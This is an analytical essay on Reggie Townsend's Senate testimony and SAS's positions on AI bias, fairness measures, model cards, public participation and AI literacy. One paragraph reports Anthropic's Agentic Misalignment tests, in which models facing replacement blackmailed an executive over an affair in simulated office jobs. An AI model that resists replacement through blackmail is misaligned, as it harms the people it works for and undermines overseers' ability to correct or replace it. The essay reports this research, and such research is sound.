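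SAS's software can reduce gaps in several measures, and SAS's *Deep Dive on the mitigateBias Action* (2023) explains that the user selects the fairness constraints. SAS's *ASSESSBIAS Procedure* shows how much this choice matters, using an example that compares two groups, nine made-up borrowers in all, on five measures. The groups' average predicted scores differ by only 0.0015, so on that measure the model looks almost perfectly fair. But their approval rates differ by 0.15 and the model's accuracy by 0.40. On equalised odds the gap is 0.50, because the model approves one of the two bad borrowers in one group and rejects the only bad borrower in the other. Nine people are far too few to judge a real model, but a bank with millions of customers could also run five tests and publish only the most flattering result.

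Other writers on equity and AI are often just as vague. For *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity* (2026), Efird, Park and colleagues reviewed 166 articles on AI and health equity, and only 22 (13%) explicitly defined health equity. The researchers warn that a vague definition risks sending resources to the most advantaged group instead of the one with the greatest need. Their search ended in January 2025, and two-thirds of the articles with a definition were from 2023 or later, so explicit definitions may be becoming more common.

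It is better to choose a fairness measure openly. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* (2023) recommends that people who use health care algorithms explicitly identify fairness issues and trade-offs. Townsend's call for bias detection would be stronger if it also required this. A lender, for example, would have to name its measure, explain the choice and report how the model did on the other measures.

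### How well documented the harm is

Townsend told the Senate that there was "ample evidence" of existing harms, but he didn't cite any. A familiar example is the recruiting model that Amazon trained on a decade of mostly male résumés, which learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". SAS retells the story in *Build without bias* and says it became much harder for women to get jobs at Amazon. Amazon has said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so although the case is good evidence that a model can learn bias from past hiring, it is weak evidence that this model kept anyone from getting a job.

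The evidence from health care is stronger. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that a large hospital used to choose patients for extra care (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). The algorithm used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white ones. Removing the bias would have raised the Black share of that group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Walker (2024), in *Daedalus*, cites the case as an example of technology repeating human bias and hiding it.

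This fits Townsend's account closely. The harm required neither intent nor data on anyone's race, and it fell on people who already received less care. It also supports his view that developers can do something about learned bias, because the bias fell by 84% when the researchers changed the algorithm to predict health as well as cost.

More recent evidence from hiring is less clear-cut. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five language models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with the applicants' gender and race randomly assigned. The models gave Black men lower scores and women higher scores than similarly qualified candidates. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. That is small for one applicant, but it adds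 up if thousands of employers use the same few models.

The study confirms that the models were biased, though it was an experiment and not a record of real hiring, and companies have since replaced those models. The results only partly fit Townsend's expectation that AI will do most harm to people who are already disadvantaged. Women have long faced discrimination at work, but these models favoured them. An employer who used history to predict whom the models would harm would have been right about Black men but wrong about women. An employer who compared only Black and white applicants might also have missed the bias against Black men, since higher scores for Black women could offset their lower ones.

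Townsend is right that there is ample evidence of biased models. Researchers know much less about how many people these models have harmed and how badly, partly because employers and lenders rarely let outsiders see their decisions.

### Present harms and the "end of humanity"

Townsend used this evidence to argue that the Senate should put most of its effort into present harms, though he conceded that extreme threats deserved a share in proportion to their probability. He added that focusing on the end of humanity "with no evidence" eroded trust. Datanami reported that he had already told journalists that responsible AI must include "responsible rhetoric about AI", and he had asked them to tone down the rhetoric.

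Townsend claims that talk of doom distracts people from real harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. Townsend could still be right that talk of doom diverts senators' time and research budgets, which are more limited than the public's capacity for worry.

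His rule for dividing the money is harder to defend, because probability alone leaves out how bad an outcome would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight million deaths. Nobody can calculate the real probability with any confidence, and a sceptic may reasonably refuse to base a budget on an invented number. It also matters whether extra spending would reduce the danger. But these are arguments about how to handle uncertainty, and Townsend's appeal to what is probable doesn't answer them.

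The claim that there is no evidence is also harder to defend now. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies in simulated office jobs. In one test, the model read emails revealing that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and blackmail in a simulation is far less serious than human extinction. But the result is still evidence that a capable system may act against the people in charge of it, which is one of the things the worried experts had predicted.

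Five months later, on the SAS blog, Townsend rejected descriptions of AI as either "an existential threat or a utopian promise". He reasoned that the people with the most influence over AI will shape it according to their beliefs, so everyone else should speak up now. This is a good reason not to treat any future as inevitable, but it doesn't make extreme outcomes unlikely, since influential people could shape AI very badly. His 2023 concession was better because it allowed the share of effort spent on extreme threats to grow as evidence came in.

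## How he ties inclusion and public understanding to AI governance

### A say for people who only use AI

Most people encounter AI as customers or as applicants it is used to judge. By then the developers have made the important decisions. Townsend told the Senate that everyone should take part in AI's "design, creation, and sustenance", and he called people "a single point of failure". In engineering, this is a part whose failure stops the whole system. He seems to mean that AI depends on human judgement at every stage, and that a team whose members share a blind spot has nobody to catch what they miss.

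This demand for inclusive contribution combines separate claims, one of which is about fair process. In his Dubai interview with TahawulTech, Townsend said that "more people must have a say" in how AI shapes their lives. That claim doesn't depend on whether their involvement improves the software, just as a town should consult residents about a new road even if the engineers would have chosen the same route.

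But hiring more widely, which is a large part of what he proposes, doesn't give the public a say. A Black engineer at a bank may notice a problem her colleagues missed, but she still works for the bank, and the applicants from her old neighbourhood didn't choose her to speak for them.

Consulting those applicants would come closer, though developers can do this for show. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes the criticism that some projects amount to "participation washing", which benefits the designers at the participants' expense and manufactures consent for undemocratic decisions. *The Right to AI* (2025) leaves open whether participation changes who holds power. In one of its nine examples, patients and clinicians helped design AI for health care, and the reported results were less diagnostic bias and more trust.

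That example supports Townsend's further claim that participation builds trust. But people may also come to trust a system after a consultation that changed nothing, and then their trust is undeserved. It matters whether participants could have changed the design or stopped the project.

### Whether diverse teams build less biased AI

Townsend also claims that wider participation reduces bias. On the Brookings panel, Miriam Vogel said that "study after study" had shown that diverse builders make better AI, but the evidence on bias is weaker than she suggested.

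Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the idea directly in *Biased Programmers?* (2020). They asked about 400 machine learning engineers, mostly from a university bootcamp, to each build an algorithm that predicted people's maths scores from their job applications. The algorithms made 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers randomly gave some engineers representative training data and others unrepresentative data. Some of the second group also got a reminder about bias, either alone or with a plain guide to correcting it. To check for discrimination, the researchers changed only a candidate's gender.

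Bad data caused most of the bias. The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. The reminder made predictions more accurate but barely reduced their bias. Engineers who understood the guide did reduce bias, but most didn't follow it.

This is evidence against the simple version of the claim, that changing who writes the code will make it fairer. It provides little evidence about Black and Latino programmers, because they made up only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people.

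Cowgill and colleagues did find that averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's, because two men tended to make similar errors. Suppose two programmers' predictions each typically miss by 10 points, and their errors have correlation r. Their average typically misses by 10 × √((1 + r)/2). With r at 0.8 that is about 9.5 points, and with r at 0 it is about 7.1, because unrelated errors partly cancel out. But if both programmers underrate women by 5 points, so does their average, which means a mixed team can be more accurate without being less biased.

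In a newer experiment, reported in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026), pairs of people ranked proposed software requirements. Pairs that were diverse in sexual orientation showed more awareness of fairness and consistently rejected requirements that put fairness at risk. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI projects at one software company, who thought diverse teams helped them identify bias. Practitioners in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) saw homogeneous teams as a warning sign, counting similarity in careers as well as demographics. These studies show what people noticed, chose or believed, but not how a finished system treated anyone.

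They do fit a more careful version of Townsend's claim, that wider participation probably helps most before a model is trained, when someone decides what it should predict. The hospital algorithm went wrong at this stage by using cost as a measure of illness, and a patient who had struggled to get care might have objected. The engineers in the 2020 experiment didn't make this choice, because the researchers gave them the target and the data.

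Including a group doesn't guarantee that the model will work well for it. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) examined people who label examples as fair or unfair for AI training. Their judgements varied with their demographics, and this affected the models trained on those judgements. But the models showed no clear tendency to work best for the group that had supplied their labels.

### His proposals to the Senate

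Townsend offered the senators ideas under each of his three headings. For literacy, he wanted a national campaign, investment in formal education, and informal efforts such as public sessions and social media. For inclusion, he wanted support for training technical and non-technical workers, and funding for the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. He also wanted "inclusive domain expertise" before anyone applies AI in health, finance or law enforcement. Finally, he wanted providers to publish model cards to complement bias detection and audits.

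President Biden had ordered a pilot of the shared resource two days earlier. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists students, nonprofits, tribal agencies and small businesses among those who struggle to afford AI development. The resource would help more of them build AI, but mainly those who already have the skills.

Townsend's proposal on domain experts depends on who counts as an expert. Both police officers and the people they stop know a lot about street stops. The word "inclusive" suggests he would invite both, but he doesn't explain who would decide if they disagreed about a system.

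### What a model card would tell a rejected applicant

A model card is a short standard summary of a model's training data, intended use and performance. Townsend compares it to a nutrition label and thinks consumers, developers and regulators could all use it. He told TahawulTech that model cards help show whether a model has drifted, contains bias or is being used outside its intended scope.

Suppose a lender's model rejects a 23-year-old's application for a $15,000 loan, and she gets hold of the model card. She might read that the developers trained the model on loans from 2015 to 2022 and intended it for loans of up to $10,000. She might also read that it wrongly rejects 10% of good borrowers overall but 18% of those under 25. She would then have good grounds to complain that the lender used the model for a larger loan than its developers intended, and that it wrongly rejects good borrowers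 her age more often.

She still wouldn't know whether she was one of the good borrowers rejected by mistake, because the card describes the model and not her case. She also wouldn't know which details counted against her, whether they were correct, or who could reverse the decision. American lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons, so a letter would fill some of the gaps, but someone turned down for a job usually has no such right.

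Comparing model cards to nutrition labels overstates how useful the cards are to the people a model affects. A shopper can read the label and put the packet back, but a loan applicant doesn't choose the lender's model, and a model card can't help her if she doesn't know there is one. At NAIAC's listening sessions in June 2023, representatives of disabled people asked for guidance on how to tell whether AI had made a decision about someone.

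It also matters who checks the model cards. SAS's software generates them automatically, which makes them consistent and easy to produce. But when CIO&Leader asked whether SAS's audits would be public or independently verified, Townsend replied that SAS couldn't audit other companies' foundation models, then described his platform's explanation features. He didn't answer the question about outside checks, which matters most if trustworthiness is to be "demonstrable".

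### Existing laws and plug adapters

Townsend doesn't think AI needs an entirely new body of law. He said in SiliconANGLE's *National AI Advisory Committee seeks to head off disruption* (2024), a report on an interview that SAS sponsored, that "it's not like with AI we're lawless here", since many existing laws already regulate it, and that companies would not get permission to "run roughshod". Vogel had said at Brookings that civil rights and disability laws, for example, apply to hiring whether a person or an AI system makes the decision.

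This matters because an employer can't escape a discrimination claim by blaming the software. But somebody has to detect the breach and enforce the law. Disparate-impact law fits Townsend's worry about unintended harm better than any other law, but federal agencies have been told since 2025 to give it low priority, so his answer is less reassuring now than when he gave it.

To address differences between countries, he returns to the plug converters he mentioned at Brookings, where he called for "at least loosely coupled" standards. In Dubai he predicted "harmonisation rather than full consistency". He thought consistent rules would be critical for cloud providers and foundation model makers, while companies like SAS, which build applications, could manage with "adapters", meaning APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

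The comparison works for connecting software but is weaker for laws. A plug adapter changes the shape of the plug but not the voltage, so an American hairdryer may still burn out in a European socket. Similarly, if one country requires lenders to test their models by ethnicity and another forbids them to collect the data, no API will satisfy both. A lender operating in both countries needs a different process in each, and may have less evidence of fairness in one.

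### The committee's plan for AI literacy

In the same month as Townsend's statement, NAIAC published *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America* (2023), a plan for a national AI literacy campaign. The plan gave priority to students, workers, underrepresented communities and adults whose jobs AI was most likely to displace. The committee cited a survey in which 15% of Black and 23% of Hispanic Americans were highly aware of AI in daily life, compared with 34% of white and 40% of Asian Americans. It also wanted offline teaching, because about a fifth of households had no internet at home.

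NAIAC proposed to reach people through institutions they already use. States would help schools and colleges teach AI literacy. Professional bodies for doctors, lawyers and social workers would add it to licensing and continuing education. Libraries, museums and broadcasters would reach other adults. Unions would demand AI training in contract negotiations. This is perhaps the best of these ideas, because it gives workers some bargaining power as well as knowledge.

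The funding plan was weaker. NAIAC wanted an AI Literacy Fund modelled on the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet access. Telecommunications companies have to pay into that fund, whereas AI companies would have contributed voluntarily. Alternatively, NAIAC suggested asking Congress to consider ways to raise revenue. It sensibly asked companies to pay for courses that weren't about their own products.

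The committee didn't name the members who drafted the plan. Townsend's Senate statement repeats three of the plan's four recommendations almost word for word, along with its survey figures on public concern. The drafters also thanked two non-members for research and support, and web links in the published file contain a SAS email address for one of them. This suggests that SAS staff helped, but it doesn't establish that Townsend wrote the plan. The plan's status is also unclear. The drafters headed it "Recommendations" but added a disclaimer that it offered no formal recommendations and didn't represent the full committee. NAIAC nevertheless listed the plan among its recommendations in its 2024 report.

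### Literacy without equity

The idea of a campaign outlasted the Biden administration. In early 2025 the committee voted to send President Trump ten priorities, including AI literacy, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*. Susan Gonzales, who led the literacy recommendation, hoped a campaign would increase curiosity and reduce fear.

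NAIAC still wanted special attention for women and underrepresented communities, but it now presented low literacy and fear mainly as barriers to AI adoption. It had also changed its definition of literacy, from a basic understanding of AI in 2023 to one that "encompasses both familiarity with and adoption of AI" in 2025. Someone who understands AI and decides not to use it would meet Townsend's definition but not NAIAC's new one.

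The Trump administration has pursued literacy mainly through schools. At the December meeting of its AI education task force, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said families should know what AI is good and bad at, and what it is good and bad for (White House, 2025). This is close to Townsend's idea of AI common sense. More than 5,000 students and 1,000 educators had registered for the Presidential AI Challenge, a small number for a country with around 50 million public school pupils. The White House announcement contained nothing about unequal harms or underrepresented groups.

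Equity did much worse under Trump. On his first day back in office, he revoked Biden's order on AI and the racial equity order with which NAIAC had aligned its priority groups. NAIAC had wanted to build its campaign on Biden's digital equity programme, but in May 2025 Trump said he would end the government's digital equity grants. That July, his AI Action Plan called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guide to managing AI risk.

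Federal policy still includes AI literacy but has mostly dropped equity. One likely reason is that literacy also serves people who only want Americans to use more AI. For Townsend this is a serious loss, because he wanted the two together. People gain little from learning about biased lending if they get less help against it.

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers and professional users of AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They must consider the staff's knowledge and training, and the people on whom they will use the system. The duty took effect in February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on itself and member states to encourage such training, so the 2024 wording may have been amended since.

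The 2024 version makes the bank train its loan officers, which partly answers the objection that literacy shifts responsibility to ordinary users. A trained officer may catch a bad decision and overrule it, which could help an applicant, but the training doesn't teach the applicant anything.

### What SAS stands to gain

SAS sells tools for the kind of governance Townsend recommends, and in October 2026 it announced that new governance software, AI Navigator, was available (SAS, 2026). The company also publishes evidence that such governance benefits businesses.

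CIO&Leader's interviewer questioned that evidence, saying that some studies link investment in ethics to higher returns but that critics think better-funded companies may simply be more ethical. Townsend offered no proof of causation, but replied that "regardless of causality", better relationships and products improve trust, and people are more likely to buy from brands they trust. He said SAS talks about a "duty to care", which means doing the right thing because it is in humanity's best interest. In his view, revenue is a welcome result but shouldn't be the objective.

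The moral answer is better because it would still hold if fairness cost money. A lender shouldn't discriminate even when discrimination is profitable. But the moral answer doesn't address the question about returns, and SAS still advertises those returns.

SAS commissioned the 2025 edition of its survey from the research company IDC. It found that organisations prioritising trustworthy AI were 60% more likely to double their return on AI projects (BizTechReports, *Trust in GenAI surges globally despite gaps in AI safeguards*, 2025). The sample was 2,375 IT professionals and business leaders (SAS, *Trust in GenAI surges globally despite gaps in AI safeguards*). The much bolder 2026 claim, reported in Gibson's *Trustworthy practices boost companies' ROI in AI* (2026), is that organisations investing in trustworthy practices were 15 times more likely to report strong or high returns (62% against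 4%).

These figures can't show that the practices caused the returns. Companies reported their own results, and managers who are proud of their firm's governance may also overstate its profits. Rich or well-run companies may do well at both, as the interviewer suggested. The 2026 report also includes data quality among the trustworthy practices, and good data would improve a model's results even at a company that didn't care about fairness. A study that followed similar companies over several years, comparing those that adopted the practices with those that didn't, would be more convincing.

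The survey also measures success from the company's point of view. A bank can earn an excellent return from a model that wrongly rejects good applicants, and the survey didn't include applicants. Gibson reports that 97.2% of users override AI recommendations at least sometimes, most often because the system couldn't provide an explanation. The SAS report takes the company's view here too, treating overrides that come from distrust as a cost to the business. Some of these overrides may be mistakes, but others will be what Townsend asked for when he told people to "trust but verify".
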